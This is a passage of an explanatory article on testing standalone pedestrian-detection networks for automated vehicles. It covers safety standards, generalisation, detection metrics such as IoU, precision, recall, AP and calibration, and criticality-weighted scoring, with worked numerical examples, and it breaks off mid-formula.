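# Testing how well single neural networks for automated driving generalise, using key performance indicators

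## Testing a single driving network: what the terms mean

An automated vehicle uses neural networks to interpret its sensor data. In many designs, each network has its own task, such as finding lane markings or pedestrians. Developers can test each network alone before it goes into a car. They run it on recorded images and compare its output with the ground truth, which is a set of labels they treat as correct. They report the results as key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurements with stated rules and usually a target. The hard part is judging generalisation, which is how well the network handles people, streets and weather that its training images did not contain. It will encounter these on the road, and a high score on one set of images may not carry over to another.

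### A pedestrian detector and its place in the car

A pedestrian detector, for example, is a network that receives one camera image and returns boxes around the pedestrians in it. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the system such a network belongs to. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply raw data. Perception software, much of it trained rather than programmed, turns the data into a world model, typically a list of nearby road users, which the planner uses to set the car's path. The detector is one component of the perception software. Its boxes usually reach the planner only after other components have merged them with radar and lidar data and tracked each person from one image to the next.

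Engineers call this an open-loop test because the network's output has no effect on the next recorded image. They can therefore run the same recording through any number of candidate networks. This kind of test also isolates the cause of an error. If a car on a test track brakes in time for a dummy, the braking alone does not show whether the camera network found the dummy at 60 metres or missed it and the lidar made up for the miss. Similarly, under a framework from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, which Hoss and colleagues review, an examiner who looks at the perception output as well as the car's path can establish at what range the system detects obstacles and whether it gets their class, position and size right.

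An open-loop test leaves out what happens after the network produces its output. Recorded images can support a comparison of perception systems, according to the survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), but a claim about driving needs further evidence on how the car's commands and motion change what its sensors pick up next. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash in which the error came after detection. A robotaxi was following an articulated bus. Its perception system had detected the rear half of the bus, but the tracking software discarded it in favour of the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the back. A test of the detector alone could have missed this error.

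An *elementary model* is one trained network that does one task and that engineers test separately from the rest of the vehicle. This assumes that the driving system has separable parts, which is not true of every car. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) discusses the end-to-end alternative, in which a single network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. Such a network may develop internal structure that looks like a pedestrian detector, but that structure can change arbitrarily when developers retrain the network on slightly different data, so there is no stable component to take out and test.

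### What the standards ask for

Most of the terms manufacturers use to argue about safety come from four documents. The oldest is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, whose second edition appeared in 2018. Manufacturers who follow it identify the hazards that malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems could cause, rate the risk of each, and develop the system with a rigour that matches the rating.

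A pedestrian detector can be dangerous even when nothing in it has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this case. Manufacturers who follow it must show that no unreasonable risk remains from *functional insufficiencies*, which are limits in what a function can do rather than broken parts or coding errors. The insufficiency may be in the specification, for example if it omits people lying on the road, or in performance, for example if the network detects people poorly against a low sun. In the standard's terms, the low sun is then a *triggering condition*, a circumstance that turns a latent weakness into hazardous behaviour. The German research institute Fraunhofer IKS (2022) illustrated these terms with the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which the system failed to detect a pedestrian correctly and avoid her.

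ISO 21448 also defines the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which the system is meant to function. For a driverless car, these are the roads, weather, lighting, speeds and traffic in which it may drive itself. An ODD might be city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow. Koopman and Widen point out that someone or something has to keep the vehicle within these limits. Older standards could leave that to a human operator, such as a pilot who declines to fly into a storm, but a driverless car has to do it itself. The ODD also determines which images a detector's test set needs. Images of snow can be left out only if the car can reliably keep itself from driving in snow.

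ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) is the most recent of the four and the only one devoted to AI in road vehicles. It covers the risk from inadequate output by a trained model and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. It concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

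The American standard UL 4600 requires the manufacturer of an autonomous product to provide a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, led its development with Underwriters Laboratories. A talk by Koopman (2021) sketches an example that starts with the claim that the system avoids pedestrians. Three smaller claims support this one: the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Each needs its own evidence, and a test of the detector provides evidence only for the first.

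In the version of UL 4600 that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a manufacturer who claims acceptable perception performance must report at least the rates of missed objects and false alarms. Underwriters Laboratories stated on publishing the standard that it defines neither pass/fail criteria nor acceptable levels of risk, so the manufacturer has to propose a pass mark and defend it.

### Why a trained network has no full specification

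In older automotive software, engineers specify what a component must do, refine the requirement step by step into code, and check each step against the previous one. A tester can then check the program against any line of the specification. ISO 26262 assumes that this is possible. Salay and colleagues, drawing on an argument by Spanfelner and others, explain that a trained network breaks this assumption because its developers supply a training set instead of a specification, and a training set is necessarily incomplete. The training process cannot also serve as a check, because it fits the network to those same examples.

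A full specification for recognising a pedestrian is hard to write. Salay and colleagues ask what one would be and offer a partial rule, that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which would rule out some false alarms. But no set of such rules covers a woman behind an umbrella, a man carrying a mattress and a child in a carnival costume. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that people's categories rest partly on examples, and conclude that functions of this kind may require machine learning.

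Nobody can write a rule that gives the correct bounding boxes for every possible image, but engineers can specify the requirement above it and the data used to train and test the network. The top-level requirement, that the component identify the pedestrians whom the car must not harm, is abstract but can be complete, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also state what the data must contain and check the data against that. Many established techniques test a component without looking inside it, so they work on a network unchanged.

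That missing layer changes what a test can achieve. Hoss and colleagues report the view that perception cannot be fully verified because no one can fully specify it, so testing it generally remains incomplete. The tester estimates an error rate from a sample, with a statistical guarantee at best. The estimate applies only to the version of the network that was tested. Salay and colleagues note that retraining can produce a different result even on the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

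### Two meanings of generalisation

When a sample is used in place of a specification, much depends on how far the result applies beyond that sample. "The network generalises well" can mean two things here, and each needs its own evidence.

Generalisation can mean that the network performs well on new samples from the same distribution as its training data. For example, a team might record 100,000 images in Munich on dry summer days, train a detector on 80,000 of them and hold back the other 20,000, which come from separate drives. The held-back images show people who do not appear in the training images, but in the same kind of street, light and clothing. If the detector finds nearly all of them, it has learned something more general than the details of its training images. However, Salay and colleagues warn that a training set can be representative overall and still contain few of the dangerous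 cases, because those cases are often rare.

Generalisation can also mean that the network performs well in conditions that differ from its training data. Suppose the team uses the same detector on the same Munich streets in January, with snow on the ground and pedestrians in hooded coats. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives. The team can't use the 20,000 summer images to estimate how many people the detector will miss in January.

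*Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for complete driving systems, measures how well a system drives separately from how much its performance drops when conditions change. It contains 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair is of a familiar kind, and the other introduces a change, such as an obstacle of a type not seen in training or a vehicle parked at an unusual angle. The generalisation gap is the relative difference in driving score between the two. A single score would not show this gap, which may be large for an excellent system and zero for a mediocre one. The same design would suit a detector, with matched sets of images instead of routes.

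Whether bad weather is a distribution shift depends on the network's training data. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) covers stop-sign detection in 972 scenarios, which combine four types of adversarial condition with three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles. Detection was steady in clear weather and degraded significantly in some of the other settings. A foggy image is a shift for a network trained without fog, but not for one trained on plenty of it. If the second network still fails, the likelier explanation is that fog hides people. More foggy training images may help the first network and do little for the second.

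The operational design domain (ODD) and the training data have different boundaries. The ODD specifies the conditions in which the car may drive, while the training distribution depends on what the team recorded. If the ODD includes winter but the recordings do not, snow causes a distribution shift for the detector even though the car is still within its ODD.

### KPIs and safety performance indicators

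A KPI for the detector is a defined measurement, with stated test data and counting rules, against which somebody can set a target. "The detector finds 97% of pedestrians" falls short of this. "The detector finds 97% of labelled pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall in test set B, which consists of night images from the intended streets" comes much closer, though it still needs a rule for when a box counts as a find. (The share found is the detector's recall, and the share of its boxes that contain a real pedestrian is its precision.)

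Some KPIs don't measure safety. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, give the example of smooth cornering. Developers have good reason to measure it because passengers like it, but it may have little or nothing to do with how often the car crashes. Other measurements, such as the number of missed pedestrians, do bear on safety, and UL 4600 has a separate term for these, *safety performance indicator* (SPI). Koopman and Kane narrow the term because people had begun to apply it to almost anything. They define an SPI as a metric, taken from actual measurement, together with a threshold, where comparing the two supports or falsifies a particular claim in the safety case, and they class all other metrics as KPIs.

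The detector's miss rate for pedestrians therefore becomes an SPI only once somebody has worked out how low it must be for the claim "the system detects pedestrians" to hold in this car, and has tied the number to that claim. Suppose one camera misses 1% of the objects it should detect. According to Koopman and Kane, whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors contribute and where the car drives. Meeting a target that the development team has picked for itself does not make the miss rate an SPI, since a team can set targets for smooth cornering too.

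An SPI is also more informative when it fails than when it passes. If the miss rate exceeds its threshold, the claim is false and the safety case needs repair. But Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) stress in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim may still be false if the miss rate stays below the threshold. For instance, the detector might miss only wheelchair users. A detector's misses are a leading indicator, which can give warning before a crash, whereas collisions are lagging indicators, which register harm only after it happens. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 does not accept reliance on lagging indicators alone.

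### KI Absicherung

KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a German industry project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022, developed much of this kind of testing. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022), it had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million, of which the federal economics ministry paid €19.2 million. Volkswagen led the consortium, and the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS coordinated the science. Other partners included Audi, BMW and Opel, suppliers such as Bosch, Continental and ZF, and several universities.

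According to *KI Absicherung*, by the research institute fortiss, established safety processes do not transfer easily to machine learning, so the project set out to build a safety argument that would work for a trained component. The partners chose pedestrian detection as their test case. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) specifies this as detection in single frames from a camera or lidar, which is almost the same as the elementary model in the running example. For example, teams at fortiss set out to measure how complete a test set is, compute how far an input can be disturbed before correct detections fail, and design a metric for a network's ability to generalise.

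The project's larger aim was for the industry to agree on how to argue that such a component is safe. Whether it succeeded is less clear than its publicity suggests. In a press release issued two days before the partners presented their results in Berlin on 23 June 2022, Fraunhofer IAIS declared that the project had created an industry consensus on method. Blank, Hüger and colleagues (2022), from Bosch, BMW and other partners, still wrote that consensus "is to be achieved" in the abstract of *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI*, dated two weeks after the event. Fraunhofer IAIS also announced in its press release that the results would go to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024.

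## How a detector's output becomes a score

Each box that a detector returns has a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence value between 0 and 1. To compute recall or precision, a tester has to decide which boxes to keep and which of those to accept as correct, and the result depends on both decisions.

### From boxes to counts

The tester first chooses a confidence cut-off and drops every box that scores below it. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) explains that raising the cut-off can only remove boxes. The numbers of correct boxes and false alarms therefore fall or stay the same, the number of missed objects rises or stays the same, and precision can rise or fall.

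The tester then compares the surviving boxes with the ground truth. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap / (area of predicted box + area of labelled box − area of overlap)

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. Suppose the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 3,000 square pixels and the two boxes together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The predicted box would be accepted at a threshold of 0.5 but rejected at 0.7.

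The same error lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. A sideways shift of 4 pixels leaves the box above with an IoU of 0.82, but leaves a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide with 0.43. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which deals with people in infrared drone images, reports that IoU breaks down for extremely tiny targets but remains stable for vehicle-mounted cameras, though a pedestrian 10 pixels wide is a hard case for a car's camera too.

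Finally, the tester pairs boxes with people. Most scoring programs allow each person one box and serve the most confident box first. If two boxes lie on the same person, the more confident one gets the match and the other becomes a false alarm. If one box overlaps two people, it goes to the one with whom its IoU is higher. This leaves three counts:

- True positives (TP) are predicted boxes that match a labelled pedestrian.
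- False positives (FP) are predicted boxes that match nobody.
- False negatives (FN) are labelled pedestrians without a matching box.

Ordinary classification has a fourth count, true negatives, for cases where the model correctly reports nothing, but boxes have no usable equivalent. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, asks how many non-objects there are in an empty image. A picture of 1920 by 1080 pixels contains about a trillion different rectangles with sides along the pixel edges. If a tester counted every empty one as a true negative, a network that never returned a box would be right well over 99.99% of the time. This rules out accuracy and the false-positive rate, which both need true negatives, so testers divide the number of false alarms by the number of images instead.

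### The standard indicators and a worked example

Four indicators follow directly from the counts:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − recall
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- false positives per image = FP / number of images

Suppose, as an invented example, that a test set has 50 images with 100 labelled pedestrians. The detector returns 90 boxes above the cut-off, and 80 of them match a pedestrian at an IoU of 0.5 or more. That leaves 10 false positives and 20 missed pedestrians. Recall is 80/100, or 0.80, precision is 80/90, or about 0.89, and there are 0.2 false positives per image.

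When the tester raises the required IoU to 0.7, only 68 boxes still match. Each of the 12 boxes that no longer match counts as both a false alarm and a missed person, even though its IoU with the person is above 0.5. Recall falls to 0.68 and precision to 0.76, and false positives per image more than double to 0.44.

With the threshold back at 0.5, the tester leaves out 15 heavily occluded people, 12 of whom the detector had missed. The detector found 77 of the remaining 85 people, so recall rises to 0.91. Precision now depends on how the scoring program treats the boxes around the three occluded people the detector did find. If it ignores those boxes, precision is 77/87, still 0.89. If it counts them as false alarms, precision drops to 0.86, even though each contains a real person.

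| Scoring rule | TP | FN | FP | Recall | Miss rate | Precision | FP per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU 0.5, all pedestrians | 80 | 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| IoU 0.7, all pedestrians | 68 | 32 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| IoU 0.5, without the 15 occluded people or boxes on them | 77 | 8 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

The network never changed, and neither did the images, yet its miss rate is anywhere between 9% and 32%.

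Segmentation networks need a different indicator, because they assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Testers compute the IoU for each class from pixel counts and then average over the C classes:

IoU of a class = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

mean IoU = (sum of the class IoUs) / C

Suppose pedestrians cover 10,000 pixels in the labels, and the network marks 9,000 pixels as pedestrian, 8,000 of them correctly. The class IoU is 8,000 / (8,000 + 1,000 + 2,000), or 0.73. True negatives can be counted here, since an image has a fixed number of pixels, but the formula leaves them out so that large areas of road and sky do not inflate the pedestrian score. The mean can still hide missed pedestrians. A nearby person may cover 40,000 pixels and a distant one 200, so missing 20 distant people loses as many pixels as missing a tenth of one nearby person.

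### What a report has to state about its scoring

In software engineering, a *test oracle* is the mechanism that decides whether an output is correct. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (Hoss, 2023) lists what testers must disclose about this mechanism so that others can interpret their counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Hoss applies the checklist to the tracking challenge of nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. The table gives the main items.

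| Choice | What the report should state | nuScenes tracking challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling policy | Who or what draws the boxes, which objects they include, and how accurate the labels are | Human annotators follow written instructions; an object needs at least one lidar or radar point |
| Field of view | Whether the labels cover the same space as the tested system | The reference sensors see at least as much as the tested ones |
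| Occlusion | Whether hidden or partly hidden people count | Follows implicitly from sensor positions and the labelling policy |
| Relevant area | Which places and objects the tester excludes | Nothing beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on class; no bicycles in bike racks |
| Matching rule | Distance measure, threshold, treatment of classes, one-to-one or otherwise | Centres within 2 metres on the ground, same class, one-to-one |
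| Timing | Which frames count, and how delays and brief gaps enter the score | Two frames per second; every missed frame counts as a false negative |

The nuScenes challenge uses a 2-metre rule instead of IoU. A box of the wrong size can still count as a match if its centre is about right, so recall from nuScenes and recall at IoU 0.5 measure different things.

Hoss uses the example of a truck to show how a reasonable-looking matching rule can score a useful detection as an error. Suppose the perception system detects only the rear end of a long truck ahead. The centre of the predicted box is far from the centre of the labelled one, so the scoring program records both a false alarm and a missed truck. Yet the system correctly located the rear end, which is the part the car behind must not hit. A looser threshold would fix this case, but it could also match a stray box to an unrelated road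 user nearby.

Exclusions can also leave out people who matter for safety. A tester might ignore anybody more than 20 metres from the road, including someone running towards it. A reasonable argument for excluding occluded pedestrians is that the planner may assume a road user behind every obstruction anyway, but this applies only if the planner in this particular car does so. A child who steps out between parked cars is heavily occluded at first, and a report that gives only the 0.91 from the worked example would conceal how often the network misses such people. The report should also give a figure that counts them.

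Timing matters even for a network that handles one image at a time. If the detector's box arrives too late for the planner to use, a comparison based on the time the image was taken still counts it as a success. Hoss therefore recommends using the time the output became available, at least when the tester wants to know what information the driving function had. At a high frame rate, a single missed frame may not affect the driving, so a tester may deliberately not count it.

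Hoss concludes that these counts cannot be defined objectively, mainly because labelling involves judgement. He finds the nuScenes instructions clear and detailed, but they still leave some properties of a box to the annotators' "best judgment". The other items are easier to define, but testers often don't publish them. When Hoss applied the checklist to an earlier experiment of his own, which used a drone as the reference, he marked several rules that he and his co-authors had not published. For example, they had removed every moment at which an object was even marginally occluded.

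He concludes that such counts can contribute reliably to a safety argument only if the tester has clearly defined how to obtain them. Even a test with no false positives or false negatives would not be enough, because a box can match a person and still put that person in the wrong place.

### Average precision and the cut-off in the car

All the indicators so far belong to one confidence cut-off. Researchers who compare detectors usually prefer *average precision* (AP), which covers every cut-off at once. To compute it, a tester sorts the boxes by confidence, adds them one at a time, and records recall and precision after each. Suppose there are four pedestrians and five boxes:

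| Confidence | Matches a pedestrian? | Recall so far | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | no | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | yes | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Precision zigzags on the way down the list. The tester smooths it by giving each recall level the best precision found at that level or any higher one. AP is the area under the smoothed curve:

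AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ

Here Rₖ is the k-th recall level, starting from R₀ = 0, and Pₖ is the smoothed precision there. In the example, AP is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.625. The last quarter of the recall range adds nothing because the detector never finds the fourth person. *Mean average precision* (mAP) is the average over all C classes:

mAP = (AP₁ + … + AP_C) / C

For a network that detects only pedestrians, the two are the same.

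This definition still allows variants. An older method averages the smoothed curve's precision at 11 evenly spaced recall levels, which gives 0.614 for the same five boxes. Padilla, Netto and da Silva, in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, count six variants besides these two forms of interpolation. Several come from COCO, a widely used image benchmark. According to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*, COCO's main score averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, while the older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses 0.50 alone. COCO also reports AP separately for small objects, those with an area under 32 × 32 pixels, such as a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 tall.

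AP is useful for comparing network designs, but it is a poor guide to how a detector performs in a car, where it runs at one cut-off. AP uses the confidence values only to put the boxes in order. Halving all five values in the table would keep the order the same and leave AP at 0.625, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the detector would go from finding three of the four pedestrians to finding none.

Nor can a team use AP to choose the cut-off. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, plotted AP against the cut-off for five detectors, and for every one of them it was highest at zero, where the detector keeps even its weakest guesses. In a car, this would pass large numbers of doubtful boxes to the next component. They argue that testers should score only the boxes that survive a properly chosen cut-off, and they use the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error for this:

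LRP = (FP + FN + sum of the localisation errors of the matched boxes) / (FP + FN + TP)

Each localisation error lies between 0, for a perfect fit, and 1. A low cut-off raises the LRP error through false alarms and a high one raises it through misses, so the minimum lies in between. *Localization Recall Precision* (Oksuz, 2018) proposed the cut-off at that minimum as the best one for a class, and found that it varies significantly between classes and detectors. A cut-off borrowed from another network is therefore a poor guess. The formula also gives the same weight to a false alarm as to a missed person, which a team building a pedestrian detector may not accept. For such a detector, recall and false positives per image at the cut-off used in the car are more informative than AP.

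### Whether the confidence values can be trusted

Other components may rely on the confidence value as well as the box. If the camera network reports a pedestrian with 90% confidence and the radar shows nothing, how the software that merges their outputs should weigh the two depends on how often detections at 90% confidence are correct. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In Lane's example, a classifier gives ten items a confidence of 0.7 and gets seven right, so it is perfectly calibrated for those items. Testers usually sort the outputs into confidence ranges, or bins, and plot the share that is correct in each.

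For detectors, the share of correct boxes in a bin is its precision. The most common summary is the *detection expected calibration error* (D-ECE), which averages the gaps between confidence and precision, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

D-ECE = Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) × |mean confidence in bin j − precision in bin j|

Suppose 60 of the 90 boxes in the worked example have confidences above 0.9, with a mean of 0.98, and 57 of these match a pedestrian. The other 30 lie between 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.87, and 23 match. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.10, and the D-ECE is 0.054. The detector is somewhat overconfident, mostly in the lower bin.

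Trained detectors often do worse than this. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) reports that their uncertainty estimates are typically unreliable. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020), which introduced D-ECE, found that the calibration error increases as boxes get closer to the edges of the image. This matters for driving because people who walk into the road from the side may first appear there.

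A team can often correct the confidence values after training without changing the network. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression, which learns from separate labelled images to map each confidence value to a more accurate one without changing the ranking of the boxes. On COCO, it cut one detector's D-ECE from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points, and AP stayed at 44.1. When they learned the correction from a different dataset, the D-ECE was 14.2, worse than with no correction. So a team that corrects its pedestrian detector needs images from the streets where the car will drive.

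D-ECE also has weaknesses. *Beyond Classification* (2023) points out that a detector's calibration depends on how many boxes the network returns, on the cut-off and on the IoU threshold. In an example from Kuzucu and colleagues, a detector trained specifically for good calibration came first at the customary cut-off of 0.30, but a simple correction applied after training beat it at every other cut-off they tried.

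For a pedestrian detector, the more serious gap is that the error of 0.054 above leaves out all 20 missed people, because a missed person has no box and so no confidence value. Lane describes a variant that counts each miss as a false alarm with a confidence of 1. With the same bins, this raises the error in the example to 0.23.

### Remaining accuracy and remaining error

Calibration treats a confident mistake much like a hesitant one, but they can have different consequences in a car. If the network is unsure, the car can fall back on something else, such as another sensor or a lower speed. If the network is confident and wrong, nothing triggers the fallback. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (2020), built two indicators on this difference. They call an output *certain* if its confidence exceeds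 a threshold and *uncertain* otherwise, and they divide by all samples in the test:

remaining accuracy rate (RAR) = certain and correct outputs / all samples

remaining error rate (RER) = certain but incorrect outputs / all samples

A system needs a low RER to be safe and also a high RAR to be useful. A network that is never certain has an RER of zero, but the car would spend all its time in fallback mode. If the tester treats the 90 boxes as the samples and sets the threshold at 0.9, 57 are certain and correct and 3 are certain but incorrect, which gives an RAR of 0.63 and an RER of 0.03. The other 30 boxes would trigger the fallback, although 23 of them are correct.

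Henne and colleagues measured this trade-off for five ways of estimating confidence. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they could reduce the RER from almost 12% to 2% by accepting an RAR of 75%. On German traffic signs, moderate thresholds removed errors with only a small drop in RAR. Deep ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, gave the best results on all three datasets, but a car would have to run every network on every image. The ordinary confidence output did surprisingly well with a small network on traffic signs but was much less useful with a larger one on CIFAR-10.

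These experiments used image classification, in which every image receives exactly one answer, whereas a detector can miss an object. The 20 missed pedestrians are left out of both rates if the samples are boxes, and the false alarms are left out if the samples are labelled pedestrians. A team that reports RAR and RER for a detector therefore has to state what it divided by and also give the miss rate, because a fallback triggered by low confidence cannot respond to a person for whom the network returned no box.

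## Weighting errors by the danger they cause

Suppose a car is driving along a city street at 50 km/h, and its detector misses a parked car 80 metres ahead and a child standing in the lane 20 metres ahead. Each error adds one false negative, so both lower recall by the same amount, although only missing the child is likely to lead to an injury. Several research groups have therefore proposed metrics that weight an error by the *criticality* of the object. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) define criticality in *EPSM* as how necessary it is to perceive the object to avoid a dangerous situation.

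To calculate most of these weights, the tester needs labelled boxes, the distance and speed of each object, and the speed of the car. This usually requires a dataset with 3D labels.

### One missed cyclist and a score of zero

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, combine distance, velocity, collision relevance and severity in one score between 0 and 1. They first presented the metric at a conference in 2020, and later proposals respond to it. It starts from an ordinary detection score:

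S_D = (MODA + MODP) / 2

MODA = 1 − (missed objects + false alarms) / labelled objects

MODP is the mean IoU of the matched boxes. It accounts for distance by reducing the IoU of a badly fitting box more when the object is closer. A system that also tracks objects gets a second score of the same kind, S_T.

The tester then predicts where everybody will be over the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus ten per cent. A missed object is collision-relevant if its gap to the car falls below the safe distance in RSS, a published set of formulas for how much room road users should keep. For each such object, the tester estimates the impact speed and notes whether the other party has a crumple zone. This gives a severity factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. The worst missed object in the frame sets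 the factor f_c for the whole frame. Another factor, f_t, falls from 1 to 0 as the delay before detection grows from 0.1 seconds to the full braking time. In effect, the score is

S = f_c × f_t × (w_D × S_D + w_T × S_T)

where the two weights sum to 1. For a detector that handles single images, w_T is 0.

Volk and colleagues demonstrate this on a scene from KITTI, a public dataset of street recordings. The detector found five of nine road users and raised no false alarms, so recall was 5/9 and precision 100%. One of the four it missed was a cyclist whom the car would probably have killed, which reduced f_c and therefore the whole score to zero. They had raised the speeds in the recording until a collision would occur, so the scene illustrates the arithmetic rather than a real near miss.

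The metric can also change which detector looks better. On KITTI recordings at their original speeds, as far as the paper indicates, Faster R-CNN had a higher mean average precision than YOLOv3 (0.64 versus 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 versus 0.48).

The severity factors involve value judgements, such as the decision that a probable serious injury halves the score. Volk and colleagues argue that a probable death is unacceptable and must give a score of zero. They spaced out the other values mainly to keep the classes distinguishable, rather than to reflect the degree of harm.

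A low weight can also hide a defect in the detector. In a simulated country-road scenario, YOLOv3 had a recall of 0.60 and a third detector, RRC, had 0.14, yet they scored 0.78 and 0.79, both "very good" on the metric's scale. Volk and colleagues defend the scores by pointing out that the scenario contains only two objects, one of them far away and irrelevant to safety. That is a reasonable defence for this road, but missing distant objects could matter on a faster one. RRC's 0.79 is also hard to reproduce. With a recall of 0.14 and no false alarms, the published formulas give at most 0.57 if every object in every frame counts equally, so the calculation probably left some objects out. A team that uses such a score should also report the unweighted miss rate.

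### Weights from distance and motion

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object its own weight instead of letting the worst one decide. Their *object criticality model* assumes that the car and the object both keep their present velocity. It uses the object's distance now, the distance at which it will pass the car, and the time until then. Each becomes a score with the same formula:

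κ = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²)

Here x is the measured value and Z the limit beyond which it no longer matters. The combined weight is

κ(object) = 1 − (1 − κ_distance) × (1 − κ_passing) × (1 − κ_time)

so one high score is enough for a high weight. With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, four cars that one detector missed had weights of 0.98, 0.89, 0.60 and 0.00. The first was right beside the test car, and the last was beyond 30 metres and not on a collision course.

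The weights replace the plain counts in recall and precision:

safety-weighted recall = Σ κ′(found) / (Σ κ(found) + Σ κ(missed))

reliability-weighted precision = Σ κ(found) / (Σ κ′(found) + Σ κ′(false alarms))

A prime marks a weight computed from the position and speed that the detector reported. Using these weights can inflate recall. Suppose there are two cars with a true weight of 0.5 each, and the detector finds only one but reports it as so close that its weight becomes 0.9. Safety-weighted recall is then 0.9, although the detector missed half of the danger. The exaggerated weight does lower precision, so the two figures need to be read together.

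Ceccarelli and Montecchi compared nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a match required the centres to lie within 0.5 metres, the ranking differed from the ranking by ordinary average precision in 567 combinations. At 4 metres, it differed in 1,425, but many of the differences were small. In one example at 0.5 metres, the detector with the highest average precision lost first place by 0.7895 to 0.7903.

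Because the ranking of detectors depends on the limits, a team could pick limits that favour its own detector. Ceccarelli and Montecchi reply that the team should set the limits from the requirements of the application, and only then choose a detector. They also defend the constant-velocity assumption. Including acceleration would describe movement better, but it would amplify any error in the estimates.

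### How badly somebody would be hurt

The object criticality model has no term for injury, so a truck and a pedestrian on the same path receive the same weight. EPSM, from the Tübingen group that developed the 2020 metric, multiplies criticality by severity for each object. It drops the terms for tracking and detection time because Gamerdinger and colleagues consider them too closely correlated with the other terms.

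For vehicles, criticality C is the largest of several scores. One depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This is about 0.99 at one second and 0.01 at four. The others cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. Pedestrians can change direction abruptly, so they count as fully critical within the distance they could walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres.

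Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For a pedestrian of age A whom a car hits at V km/h, the probability of death or serious injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = −2.9893 + 0.0013 V² + 0.0286 A

At 50 km/h this gives a risk of 62% for an eight-year-old and 93% for an eighty-year-old, which EPSM converts to severities of 0.50 and 0.74. A detector therefore loses fewer points for missing the child. The model describes how easily people of different ages are injured. Gamerdinger and colleagues present its basis in real accidents as an advantage, but accident data cannot settle whether frailty should determine the penalty. The conversion also treats any probability below 50% as harmless. At 30 km/h the child's risk is 17%, and the severity drops to 0.14.

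The object score gives extra weight to the worst misses:

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

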